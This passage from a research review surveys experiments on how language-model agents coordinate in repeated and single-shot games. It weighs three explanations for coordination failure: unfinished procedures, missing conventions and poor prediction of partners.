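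*FAIRGAME* (2025) tested four other models from that period in repeated games, with differing results. In the first round, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose different options from their partners, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched more often. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well. Mistral Large still mismatched fairly often, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. A high matching rate doesn't by itself show that agents are taking turns, because a pair also matches every time if one agent always gives way to the other.

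These models are old, and the newer tests above mostly use single encounters. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still cites GPT-4 as its example of a model that fails to take turns.

### Three possible causes

Agents may fail to reach a shared choice because they can't finish a procedure that would work, have no common convention, or predict their partners badly. The experiments only partly separate these causes.

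Failure to finish is clearest in the number game, where agents see every proposal, have 50 rounds and care only about agreement. Trouble with the vote to stop can't be the whole explanation, because Anand and Pappas used a fixed number of rounds and no vote, and their agents still failed in one to four of every ten runs without saboteurs. Success went from 7 runs in 10 with ten rounds to 9 in 10 with thirty, but that difference could be chance. Games that consist of a single choice have no procedure to finish.

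The best evidence that the agents lack a shared convention comes from giving them a principle that doesn't require one. Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary code or an arbitrary division of roles. In the cat-and-dog game, they paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination. Average rewards ranged from −1 to 7 without the principle, but with it every pair earned the safe 5 in all five of its games. Giving the agents examples of good coordination in other games worked much less well.

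The principle can lower earnings when players have time to build a code together. In a ten-round version of a similar game, copies of GPT-5.2 earned 83 on average without the principle. With it, they took the safe choice in every round and so earned 50. The principle would also be of little use in the running example, which has no safe choice.

Agents also seem to predict their partner's choices badly, even when the partner is a copy. When told that its partner was an identical model, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time. It then turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the signal. Akata and colleagues improved GPT-4's coordination by prompting it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method called social chain-of-thought. Hayler and colleagues think that poor prediction and a failure to notice that no convention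 exists both contribute, but they caution that their own results don't separate the two.

In Cobben and colleagues' game without conflicting preferences, pairs of different models matched about 8 points less often than pairs of copies of the same model, as one would expect if copies share habits that serve as a convention. When preferences conflicted, mixed pairs matched 6 points more often than copies on average, though results varied by model. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from playing with other models, while Claude 4.5 Opus lost 9. Cobben and colleagues attribute the average gain to copies' tendency to insist on their own favourites, a shared habit that prevents them from matching.
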